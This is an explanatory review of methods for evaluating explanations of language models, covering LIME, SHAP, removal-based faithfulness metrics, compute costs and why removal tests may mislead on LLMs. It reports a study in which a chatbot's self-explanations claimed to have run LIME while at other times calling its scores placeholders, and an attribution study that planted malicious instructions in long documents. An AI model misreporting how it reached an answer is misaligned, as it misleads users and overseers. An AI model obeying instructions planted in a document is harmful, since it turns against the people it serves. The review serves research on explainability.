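# Evaluating explanations of large language models: the limits of metrics built for small models, and the scalable alternatives

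## What is an explanation of a model, and how is it usually evaluated?

An explanation of a machine-learning model is an account of why the model gave a particular output, such as why a bank's classifier turned down a loan or why a chatbot recommended one drug over another. The field of explainable AI (XAI) develops methods for producing explanations and metrics for judging how good they are. Most of this work developed around classifiers, which are models that sort an input into one of a few classes. A classifier might label a film review as positive or negative, for example. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, instead write text of any length, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Whether the older metrics also work for LLMs depends on what each metric measures and what assumptions about the model it relies on.

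### Kinds of explanation

The most studied kind of explanation is *feature attribution*, which scores each part of the input by how much it influenced the output. These parts, called features, may be columns in a table, patches of an image or words in a sentence, and people often view the scores as a heat map laid over the input. A *written explanation* gives reasons in ordinary sentences, and it is called a *self-explanation* when the model under study writes it about its own output. The *chain of thought*, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, is often used as a self-explanation.

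A description of internal states concerns what the model's intermediate calculations represent, rather than the input words. One older technique is probing, which is covered in *Towards Transparent AI*, a survey of explanation methods for language models (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Researchers freeze a model, collect the lists of numbers it computes for each word, and train a small classifier to recover some property from those numbers, such as whether the word is a noun. If the classifier succeeds, the numbers contain that information, but the model may not use it.

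Reviews of the whole field include other kinds of explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) includes explanations by example, such as the smallest change to a loan application that would have got it approved, and surrogates, which are simple, readable models that imitate a complicated one.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be good in two senses. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects what drove the model's output. *Plausibility* is how convincing it seems to people, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized research on language processing for repeatedly conflating the two. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model made it. Such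 an explanation may be worse than one that looks wrong, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

Testing whether explanations help people make better decisions does not show whether the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the nicer-looking heat maps and make better decisions, even though none of the heat maps would accurately describe the model. Asking people whether an explanation is faithful is no better a test, because anyone who understood the model well enough to answer would not need the explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues add that a viewer who sees an odd-looking heat map cannot tell whether it is a faithful explanation of a flawed model or an unfaithful explanation of a sound one.

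So tests of faithfulness have to examine the model itself. They still rely on assumptions, and Jacovi and Goldberg traced the tests in use to three of them. The first is that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way. The second is that a model reasons similarly about two similar inputs if it makes similar predictions for them. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore wanted researchers to measure whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a given model or range of inputs, instead of treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question.

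### LIME and SHAP

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, is one of two feature attribution methods that appear throughout the literature on metrics. It explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model that approximates the original model on similar inputs. For a text classifier, LIME makes many copies of the text with random words deleted, runs the classifier on each copy and records the probability of the class in question. It then fits a linear model limited to a few words, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original text. The linear model's weights are the explanation. With 5,000 copies, LIME explained a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop; a prediction by Inception, an image network, took about ten minutes. In one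 demonstration, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" got 94% of unseen posts right. LIME's output showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting", which the accuracy figure alone would have hidden. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the atheism class.

The way LIME weights its copies is a rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replaced it with a rule from game theory and called the result SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Imagine the features joining the input one at a time, in some order, with the model's output changing as each arrives. A feature's *Shapley value* is the average change it brings on arrival, over all possible orders. Write n for the number of features and v(S) for the model's output when it has only the features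 in the set S. Then the Shapley value of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before i.

Lundberg and Lee showed that only the Shapley value formula gives an additive explanation three properties at once. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output with no features (local accuracy). A feature that is absent gets zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall (consistency). Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP averages over values the feature might have had. For convenience, it often treats the features as independent, which is false for words in a sentence. Kernel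 SHAP, the version that works on any model, is LIME with the one weighting that makes the linear fit return Shapley values.

### Removal scores and a worked example

Both methods yield a ranking of features, and the obvious way to check a ranking is a *perturbation test*: change or remove part of the input and see whether the output moves as the explanation implies. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, defined two such tests. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted class on the full input x, and let R be the parts that the explanation ranks highest. Then

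comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x with R removed)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the model loses confidence without the parts in R. For sufficiency, however, a low score is good, because it means that R alone nearly reproduces the prediction.

A hypothetical loan classifier uses an applicant's income, debt, credit history and years in the current job to predict repayment. For one applicant, it gives a 0.90 probability of repayment. Without income the probability is 0.50, and with income alone it is 0.80. An explanation that ranks income first has a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 and a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10.

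Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every subset of features. Four features have 2⁴ = 16 subsets, counting the empty one, so 16 evaluations are enough. The table lists the remaining values.

| Other features present | Output without income | Output with income | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| debt | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| history | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
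| job | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| debt, history | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| debt, job | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| history, job | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| debt, history, job | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

The formula weights the first and last rows by 1/4 each and the six rows between them by 1/12 each, so income's Shapley value is 0.125 + 0.225 + 0.100 = 0.45. The same 16 numbers give 0.083 for debt and 0.033 each for history and job. Apart from rounding, the four values sum to 0.60, which is the difference between 0.90 and the 0.30 the model gives when it has no information.

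The table also shows how a bad explanation would score. One that ranked debt first would have a comprehensiveness of only 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 and a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, which is worse on both measures. Each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. With 20 features there are more than a million, and a page of text has hundreds of words, so the amount of computation becomes a separate problem for language models.

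### The other families of metric

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, sort the usual metrics into six families. The faithfulness family includes the two removal scores above and many similar metrics. One of them, selectivity, replaces the features one by one in order of importance and tracks how quickly the prediction falls. It comes from image research, where it is called pixel flipping. To run it on tables with Quantus, a widely used library of metrics, Pereira and colleagues had to reshape every row into a four-dimensional array so that the software would treat each column as a pixel.

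Robustness metrics measure how much an explanation changes when the input barely changes. For example, a person with an income of 30,100 should get much the same explanation as a person with 30,000. Pereira and colleagues made 20 slightly altered copies of each row, explained them all, and recorded the average and largest changes in the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg note that such small changes are hard to make to text because words are discrete. Stability alone also doesn't show that an explanation is true, since a method that returned the same heat map for every input would get a perfect score.

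Localisation metrics check whether the highlighted area falls where it should, such as inside the outline of the dog when an image model has answered "dog". A table row has no spatial layout, so Pereira and colleagues exclude these metrics for tabular data. Complexity metrics give better scores to explanations that rely on few features. The usual formula is the entropy of the features' shares of the total attribution, which runs from 0, when one feature has all the attribution, to the natural logarithm of the number of features, when all shares are equal. For the loan applicant, income has 75% of the total, and the entropy is 0.81 out of a possible 1.39.

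Randomisation tests scramble the model's learned parameters and recompute the explanation. If the heat map hardly changes, it cannot have depended on what the model learned. Axiomatic tests check formal properties of the method, such as whether the attributions add up as local accuracy requires. Shapley values satisfy local accuracy by construction, so this test does little to distinguish Shapley-based methods from one another. Pereira and colleagues also found axiomatic metrics too closely tied to particular classes of method for a broad comparison.

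Many evaluations also measure agreement with *human rationales*, the passages that annotators mark as evidence for the right answer. DeYoung and colleagues count a highlighted span as a match if the words it shares with an annotator's span make up more than half of all the words the two spans cover. If an annotator marks the five words "a complete waste of time" and the explanation highlights the last three, the ratio is 3/5, a match. Other versions score agreement word by word, or check whether the explanation ranks the marked words above the rest. DeYoung and colleagues say explicitly that these scores measure plausibility, since a model may have relied on something no annotator would mark. In LIME's newsgroup example, the classifier depends on the word "Posting", which no annotator would mark as evidence of atheism, so an explanation that correctly showed this dependence would score badly.

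Comparing explanations with a supposed right answer remains popular despite this weakness. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups. The metrics in the largest group, which has 119 references, score explanations against datasets with known or annotated answers. The second largest group, with 75 references, consists of tests that remove or alter features in the order the explanation gives. Few of the 41 groups include a threshold for a good score.

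### Disagreement among the metrics

No explanation method does best on every measure. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) compared eight attribution methods on a film-review classifier. DeepLIFT had the highest faithfulness overall, Integrated Gradients gave the simplest explanations, and SHAP came closest to the human rationales. Explanation methods also contradict one another. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared methods on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, by checking whether they picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same sign.

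Faithfulness metrics fail to settle which explanation method to believe when methods disagree, even on small tabular models. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) compared three metrics on five tabular datasets. The first, the prediction gap, is the average change in the output after adding random noise to the top k features. The second, ablation, perturbs features in order of importance and tracks the loss in the model's performance. The third compares the overall geometric shape of different sets of explanations without perturbing anything.

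They first tested the metrics on synthetic data, using a linear model whose true attributions follow from its coefficients. They shuffled a growing fraction of the explanations among the inputs, which should make a sound metric's score steadily worse. Ablation scores worsened steadily, but the geometric metric hardly changed until half the explanations were mismatched, and the prediction gap moved up and down.

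On the other datasets, the three metrics' rankings showed little correlation, and the prediction gap depended heavily on its settings. For a spam classifier, one variant of the explanations scored best when k was 11 or less, another when k was from 12 to 41, and a third when k was above 41. With one kind of noise, random numbers scored higher than one of the real explanations. Barr and colleagues tested only three metrics on small networks, so their results don't show that every faithfulness metric is unreliable, but they do show that a faithfulness score can reflect the evaluator's settings as much as the explanation.

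Better settings would not remove all the disagreement. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove as much with a model of four features. Its output on the full input is 20 (divide by 20 to read it as a probability), and removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1. Alongside comprehensiveness and sufficiency they compute *infidelity*, the average squared gap between the change that the attributions predict under a perturbation and the change that actually occurs. In this example each perturbation removes a single feature. Three explanations then compete:

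| Attributions for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each metric ranks a different explanation highest, and none of these rankings is wrong. The first explanation exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but the model outputs only 1 when given just features 1 and 2. Features 3 and 4 each look unimportant when removed alone, but removing both severely damages the output. An explanation that is accurate for single removals may not be accurate for pairs, and calling an explanation "faithful" doesn't specify which kind of removal should count.

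Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is not a fully specified requirement, and that an evaluator has to choose and defend which comparisons to make and how to combine them. This choice can matter legally. In the United States, a lender that rejects an applicant must state its principal reasons, and the metric partly determines which reasons are judged accurate.

Faithfulness metrics also disagree about written explanations. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two such metrics to explanations from four language models on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions. The metrics gave opposite results on 48% of the items on average, close to the 50% expected if each result were a fair coin flip. The rate ranged from 36% for one Mistral model to 54% for the larger of two Llama models.

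### What changes with a large language model

Language models have all of these problems and several more, the most obvious of which comes from their size. Each evaluation in the loan example is a *forward pass*, one run of the model on one input, and a forward pass takes far more compute in an LLM than in a four-feature classifier. Inputs are also much longer. Palikhe and colleagues point out that most XAI methods were developed for models that handled shorter contexts and simpler features. A long document may state the same fact in several places, so deleting one mention may not change the output even if the model relied heavily on that fact. Deletion also leaves broken sentences, and a model's reaction to those may be a poor guide to how it reads whole ones.

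Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both use p(x), the probability of one predicted class, so they don't directly apply to a three-paragraph answer, which has no class. A researcher can use the probability of that exact text instead, but then a reply with the same meaning in other words counts as a change. Attribution scores also can't capture everything that drives an answer, because some of it is not in the input. If a user asks who wrote *Middlemarch*, an attribution can assign all the weight to the title, and that may be correct. But the model learned in training that George Eliot wrote the book, and scoring the words of the question can't reveal that knowledge.

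An LLM can also write its own explanation when asked. Its fluency makes the explanation plausible, but Jacovi and Goldberg warned against mistaking plausibility for faithfulness. The older metrics are little help in evaluating these self-explanations, because most of them require a list of numbers as input rather than text.

*Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) argues broadly that XAI metrics neglect modern models. It claims that current metrics struggle with the complexity of LLMs, that existing tools cover one kind of data at a time when models increasingly mix text with images, and that perturbation-based methods require too much computation to use at scale. It is a position paper and asserts the gap more than it demonstrates it. It reviews the tools and cites other work, but it reports no experiment in which a standard metric gives a wrong result on an LLM.

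It also conflates two problems that need different solutions. A metric that takes too much compute may still be valid, and a faster approximation could make it practical. Reducing the compute doesn't help if the metric's assumptions fail on LLMs, because its results will still be misleading.

The counts from Dembinsky and colleagues give part of the argument firmer support. Of their 41 groups of metrics, 25 apply to feature attribution, but they found only 2 that had been used on written explanations. Their literature search ended in January 2025, so newer tests are missing. They are more hopeful than Seth and Sankarapu about transfer. They judge that 17 of the groups could work on written explanations, and that most metrics could in principle be adapted to generative models, for example by replacing accuracy with a measure of likelihood. They did not test this experimentally, and they describe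 the transfers as unvalidated.

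## How much does it cost to run these metrics on a large language model?

A forward pass through the four-feature loan classifier costs almost nothing, so nobody needs to count them. With an LLM, the count decides which evaluations are affordable. When an evaluator compares several explanation methods on the same model, a rough total is

tokens processed = examples × methods × (passes to explain + passes to score) × tokens per pass

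Suppose we compare five explanation methods on 200 prompts of 1,000 tokens each, and every method works by leaving out one token at a time. One explanation takes 1,000 passes over 999 tokens, or about a million tokens. Scoring it for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, with five cut-offs for each, adds at most ten passes. The whole comparison processes about a billion tokens, 99% of them to produce the explanations.

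Computing exact Shapley values by running the model on every subset of the input's parts takes far more compute. An input with 20 parts has about a million subsets, and one with 30 has more than a billion. If each token counts as a part, a 1,000-token prompt has about 10³⁰¹ subsets, which is too many for anyone to ever run.

### Long answers and retraining

If the answer is fixed, an LLM can take the prompt and the answer together and compute the probability of every answer token in a single forward pass. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. A longer answer makes the pass take longer but doesn't add passes. Computing time rises faster with length if the metric needs a new answer to every altered prompt, because the model has to generate each answer token by token.

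Gradient methods use a backward pass, which works through the network's calculations in reverse to find how sensitive the output is to each input. Explaining the probability of the whole answer takes only one backward pass, but explaining each token of a 300-token answer separately may take 300.

Some metrics also require training. ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), a test from image research, deletes from every training example the features that an explanation ranks highest, trains a new model on what remains, and measures how much accuracy drops. Testing five explanation methods at five removal levels would take 25 training runs, and ROAR also needs an explanation of every training example. By a common rule of thumb, training on a text takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass over it. Retraining a model on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take as much computation as 30 million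 of the leave-one-out explanations above.

Retraining a model many times is feasible only for small networks. To study how training images affect predictions, *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used results from 300,000 retrainings of an image classifier, each on half of a set of 50,000 small images. Repeating only the last stage of an LLM's training would take less compute than retraining from scratch, but the model would keep whatever it had already learned from intact text.

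### Fewer parts and fewer subsets

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to score sentences or passages instead of tokens. If the 1,000-token prompt has 50 sentences, leaving out each in turn takes 50 passes and about 49,000 tokens, a twentieth of the original computation. But the explanation can then no longer show which word in a sentence mattered, such as "not".

A more selective version scores only the phrases that matter for a given purpose. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) uses a language model to pick out the ambiguous phrases in a question. In a question about a man in a suit who walks into a bank, "the man in the suit" and "the bank" are both ambiguous. Two phrases have only four subsets to evaluate. However, the scores explain why the model is uncertain about the question, rather than why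 it gave its answer.

Another option is to average each part's contribution over a random sample of the orders in which the parts could be added, instead of over every possible order. Each order takes about one pass through the model per part, so 20 orders of 200 passages take about 4,000 passes. Sampling makes the estimates noisy, and they can be very noisy with few orders.

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in *TracLLM* by planting malicious instructions in long documents. They split each document into 100-word passages and used each method to pick the five passages most responsible for the model's wrong answer. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one dataset, whose documents average about 11,000 words. Precision is the share of the picked passages that contained a planted instruction.

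| Method | Seconds per explanation | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to cite the passages | 2.2 | 0.22 |
| Running each passage alone | 4.2 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 8.8 | 0.06 |
| Leaving out each passage in turn | 192 | 0.17 |
| TracLLM | 404 | 0.94 |
| Shapley values, 5 random orders | 456 | 0.68 |
| Shapley values, 20 random orders | 1,876 | 0.95 |

TracLLM reduces the number of passes by searching in rounds. It divides the document into a few large groups of passages, scores the groups, keeps the five highest-scoring ones, splits each of those in half and repeats until every group is a single passage. With 200 passages and 20 random orders, this takes six rounds and about 1,200 passes, compared with 4,000 for scoring every passage directly. Later passes are also shorter, because discarded passages are removed from the prompt. The savings grow with document length. At 40,000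 words, Shapley values with 20 orders take 18 times as much computation as TracLLM.

In exchange, TracLLM returns only a handful of passages, and it permanently discards a relevant passage if its group scores badly in an early round. Wang and colleagues prove that this can't happen in two idealised cases, which real documents may not fit: when the answer appears only if all the responsible passages are present, and when any one of them is enough. The proof also requires the search to keep at least as many groups as there are responsible passages.

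The table also shows that more computation doesn't guarantee a better explanation. Leaving out passages did badly because the attackers' instruction appeared five times, so removing one copy left four that still produced the same answer. Running each passage alone took about a hundredth of TracLLM's time and did equally well, since any single copy was enough. But when Wang and colleagues split the attack between two passages that worked only together, running each passage alone found 14% of the malicious passages, compared with 95% for TracLLM.

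The software package *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) restricts the subsets differently. One version computes Shapley values inside a small window that slides along the input, while everything outside the window stays in place. A window of w parts has 2ʷ subsets, and an input of n parts has n − w + 1 windows. With 20 parts and a window of three, this takes 18 × 8 = 144 calls to the model instead of about a million.

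The window can miss repeated information. Suppose the first and last sentences of a four-sentence prompt both state a fact, and either one is enough for the model to answer. With a window of two, one copy is always present when the other is removed, so both sentences score zero. Their true Shapley values are one half each. Naudot and colleagues prove that the window's scores need not add up to the total effect, and that two parts with identical effects can get different scores. They tested the package only on prompts listing 4 to 10 medical symptoms, so the results are little evidence of how it performs on long documents.

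Unlike ordinary classifiers, chatbots usually choose words with some randomness, so the same subset of the input can produce different answers, and the Shapley values may then fail to add up. Averaging several answers per subset reduces the noise but multiplies the number of calls. llmSHAP can instead store the first answer for each subset and reuse it. The values then add up, and for 20 parts the number of calls falls from about 21 million to one million, but the model looks more predictable than it is.

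### Shortcuts that rely on the model's structure

Some words matter only in combination. In "Her acting never fails to impress", the words "never" and "fails" are jointly positive, which separate scores for each word can't express. A 100-word text has millions of combinations of up to five words to check, and earlier methods for measuring interactions could handle only about 20 inputs.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) handles about 1,000 inputs by assuming that only a few combinations of inputs have much effect. It chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, which recovers a message from a noisy signal, and decodes the important combinations from the model's outputs. SPEX needs about 20,000 passes for 100 inputs. Under the paper's settings, 1,000 inputs need only 1.5 times as many passes as 100.

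ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many passes as SPEX, but in actual time it was only three to five times faster. It runs the model on random subsets, trains a set of decision trees to imitate the outputs, and extracts the interactions from the trees. It also assumes that when a large combination matters, the smaller combinations inside it usually matter too. Butler and colleagues found this nested pattern in 20 examples from two tasks. On average, more than 80% of the combinations made by removing one part from a top combination were also among the strongest. Both methods can fail when their assumptions are wrong, and in simulations without the nested pattern, the decision trees did poorly.

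An evaluator with access to a model's internals can avoid most of the repeated passes. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) store the model's intermediate results during one forward pass, then trace a chosen output token's score back through a simplified, linear version of each layer. This scores every input token and internal component at once. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, their method took 129 seconds, while activation patching, which reruns the model for each component, took 5,371 seconds.

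The linear version leaves out some interactions between components, and storing the intermediate results takes a lot of memory. Jantsch and colleagues compared the method with exact patching on 1,024 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, and found that the two methods' top 20 had 14 heads in common. That may be good enough for finding candidates to examine more closely.

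Reusing cached prefixes reduces computation without any approximation. Most LLMs process text from left to right, so their calculations for a token depend only on that token and those before it. If the altered prompt first differs from the original at token 600, the software can reuse its stored results for the first 599. For a leave-one-out explanation of a 1,000-token prompt, this reduces the number of tokens processed from about a million to half a million. Caching saves very little when a method masks a random half of the prompt, because the first change usually comes within the first few tokens.

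### Using the model's own explanation as a guide

An LLM can score its own inputs in the same call that produces its answer, so self-explanation takes far less compute than any other method. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether these scores are good, and whether they could at least guide a search that takes more compute. Entity resolution means deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, such as a camera listed by two shops. They tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets.

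Faithfulness was measured by removing the top-ranked 10%, 20%, 33%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the features, plotting the model's accuracy (its F1 score) at each level, and taking the area under the curve. A low value is good because it means accuracy fell quickly. Self-explanations scored between 0.13 and 0.32, while methods that perturb the input scored below 0.1. The self-explanations also changed with the wording of the request, and the models' accounts of where the scores came from were inconsistent. ChatGPT-5's responses often described running LIME, but sometimes described the numbers as placeholders.

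Their hybrid method, Ellmer, uses these unreliable scores only to decide where to look:

1. It asks for a self-explanation with three different prompts.
2. It keeps the features that most often appear near the top, normally half of the record's fields or five individual words.
3. It adds more features if the chosen ones account for too little of the total score.
4. It runs an ordinary perturbation method on those features alone.

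Ellmer was nearly as faithful as the full search, with an average difference of 0.01 for one of the underlying methods, though the full search kept a small but statistically significant advantage. Teofili and colleagues report a saving of up to tenfold in their abstract and ten- to a hundredfold in their results. Ellmer can miss a feature that drove the answer if the model never mentions it, but it was less fragile than the self-explanations that guide it. Claude's self-explanations were much less faithful when its answer was wrong, at least with two of the three prompts, while Ellmer's explanations showed almost no such gap.

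### Paying for the score

When an explanation takes little compute to produce, scoring it can take more. Layer-wise Target Propagation explains an output token with one forward and one backward pass. To evaluate it, Jantsch and colleagues blanked out growing numbers of top-ranked tokens, then kept only those tokens and blanked out the rest. Each step needs its own forward pass, so scoring takes more passes than explaining.

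The entity-resolution study's test sets had 9,568 record pairs. Six removal levels produce 57,408 altered pairs for each explanation method and each model, and five repetitions bring the total to 287,040. Testing fewer pairs would take less computation but would make small differences between methods harder to detect.

The choice of metric affects how much computation can be reused across explanation methods. Comprehensiveness removes different words for each explanation, so every method needs its own passes. Kang and colleagues instead measure how well an explanation predicts the model's output on 10,000 random maskings of each example, and Butler and colleagues use 1,000. Those passes take a lot of compute, but they don't depend on the explanation, so an evaluator can run them once for all methods. Wang and colleagues needed no extra passes to compute precision because they had planted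 the instructions themselves.

### Would cheaper computing solve the problem?

Cheaper computing would solve part of the problem, though it can't make an invalid metric valid. If the price of each pass fell 1,000-fold, leave-one-out explanations and removal scores would be practical for many more models and prompts. Exact Shapley values could cover only about ten more input parts, because each added part doubles the number of passes and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Longer prompts would use up some of the saving. Doubling a prompt's length doubles both the number of leave-one-out passes and the length of each, so the token count quadruples. Models that reason at length before answering also need more compute for every call that generates a new answer.

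An outside evaluator can't run gradient methods or Layer-wise Target Propagation on a closed model, whatever the computing budget, because both need access to the model's internals. If the developer also hides the output probabilities, the evaluator has to compare the model's whole answers to the original and altered prompts. Wang and colleagues do this with BLEU, which measures word overlap, while Naudot and colleagues compare numerical representations of the answers' meaning. Both methods require the model to generate a new answer for every altered prompt, and neither can detect a drop in the model's confidence if the wording stays the same.

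## Do removal tests still measure faithfulness on a large language model?

A removal test is valid only if the model handles the shortened text much as it handled the original. No amount of compute can guarantee this, and there are several reasons to doubt it for LLMs.

### The three assumptions

Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions, each with a consequence for testing. Under the *model assumption*, models that make the same predictions reason alike, so a method that explains two such models differently must be wrong about at least one of them. Under the *prediction assumption*, similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning, so a method fails if it gives different explanations for two nearly identical inputs with the same output. Under the *linearity assumption*, some parts of the input matter more than others and each contributes independently. Comprehensiveness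 and sufficiency depend mainly on this last assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg described without endorsing.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that all three assumptions fail on LLMs. It is an opinion paper about self-explanations, but its objections apply to removal tests in general. An LLM can answer the same prompt differently on two runs, so a changed answer doesn't necessarily mean that the reasoning changed. Removing a comma can also change the answer, so two inputs that look alike to a person may not be alike to the model. And an LLM may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training.

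The first objection is the least serious. Tests that use the model's probabilities directly avoid much of the variation between runs, and tests that need generated text can average several answers.

Sensitivity to trivial edits is harder to deal with. Every deletion is also an edit, so part of any drop may come from the changed wording rather than the lost information. Herrewijnen and colleagues want evaluators to treat this sensitivity as a separate source of variation. Evaluators could do this by making harmless edits to the same prompt and measuring how much the output changes.

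The linearity assumption is false for many ordinary tasks. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives an example from fact-checking, where the name "Rodney" appears both in a claim and in the evidence for it. The verdict depends on the two mentions matching, so neither mention is enough alone.

### When the model fills the gap

According to earlier work that Herrewijnen and colleagues cite, LLMs sometimes still predict the sentiment of a text after every sentiment word is removed. LLMs also answer questions when the text lacks the information needed.

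A hypothetical review reads, "The acting was wooden, the script was dull, and I left before the end." An explanation highlights "wooden" and "dull". The model gives "negative" a probability of 0.97 on the full review and 0.95 without those two words, so comprehensiveness is only 0.02. This low score could mean that the explanation is wrong and the model relied on the reviewer leaving early all along. But the model may instead have relied on the two adjectives in the full review and switched to the early exit only after they were removed. The explanation of the full review would then be correct despite its low score.

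Herrewijnen and colleagues note that an unchanged prediction after removal can count as evidence against the explanation. That inference works only if the model uses the same evidence before and after the removal, which is in doubt. A low score on an LLM is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is unfaithful.

The same thing happens with longer outputs. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tested explanations of generated biographies by removing the prompt sentences each explanation had selected and having the model write the biography again. The models could write plausible text from stored knowledge, which limited how much the removal could change the output with every explanation method.

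### Broken text

High scores can be misleading for a different reason. Deleting words leaves a text unlike the model's training data (an *out-of-distribution* input), so the model's confidence may fall because the text is broken, even if the deleted words weren't important to its prediction.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) showed why this matters even for small models. Suppose a researcher trains BERT, an early language model, to label single words as positive or negative, then measures a word's importance by replacing it with BERT's mask symbol. Every score then depends on the model's output for the mask symbol. The sentiment training never included that symbol, so the output depends largely on the model's random starting values and training settings, and a different random seed could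 give the same word a different importance.

Hase and colleagues object that people take the score to reflect what the model learned about the changed words, when part of it reflects accidents of training. They do not dispute that, for one particular trained model, changing the words caused the drop.

They also tested how much the method of removal affects accuracy by removing the same words in five different ways. They trained ten copies each of BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on two datasets, then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words. Replacing words with the mask symbol, or blocking the model's attention to them, usually preserved accuracy best. Setting the words' internal vectors to zero gave accuracy up to 10 points lower than using the mask symbol, and cutting the words out gave accuracy up to 5 points lower than the best method.

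Choosing what to put in place of removed words is harder with LLMs. BERT's original training consisted of guessing masked words, so it at least included the mask symbol. Most LLMs were trained to predict the next word and have no such symbol. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, points out that typing "[MASK]" into the prompt of such a model keeps the other words in position but adds a string that is foreign to the model. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) instead replaced prompt sentences with the end-of-text token, which is familiar to the model, but not in the middle of a prompt.

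Chatbots can also refuse to answer, which a two-class BERT model can't do. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that unnatural text can trigger refusals. Suppose a chatbot gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 and "negative" 0.10. After a deletion, it gives 0.36 to "positive", 0.04 to "negative" and 0.60 to saying that it can't tell. Comprehensiveness is 0.54, a high score, but "positive" is still nine times as likely as "negative". Rescaling the two labels' probabilities to add up to one would show no change. Neither number is clearly correct, since a model that declines to answer may have lost real evidence or may only be reacting to garbled text.

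### Measuring a change in a written answer

When the output is free text, one solution is to track the probability of the original answer while removing parts of the prompt. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* did this with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, removing sentences from most to least important. The faster the probability fell, the better the explanation scored. The weakness is that the words of a fixed answer help predict one another. If the answer is "George Eliot", the word "George" makes "Eliot" likely whatever is left of the question.

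The alternative is to generate a new answer and compare its meaning with the original's. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* used a second model to check whether the original sentence followed from the new text, and averaged the results over three random seeds. This method allows for rewording, but the second model's mistakes affect the score.

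Even with a simple probability, the choice of scale can change which deletion appears to have the larger effect. A common alternative to raw probability is the *logit*, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches differences near 0 and 1. Suppose a deletion lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.98 in one text and from 0.60 to 0.50 in another. The second drop is over five times larger in probability (0.10 against 0.018), but the first is almost six times larger in logits (2.3 against 0.4).

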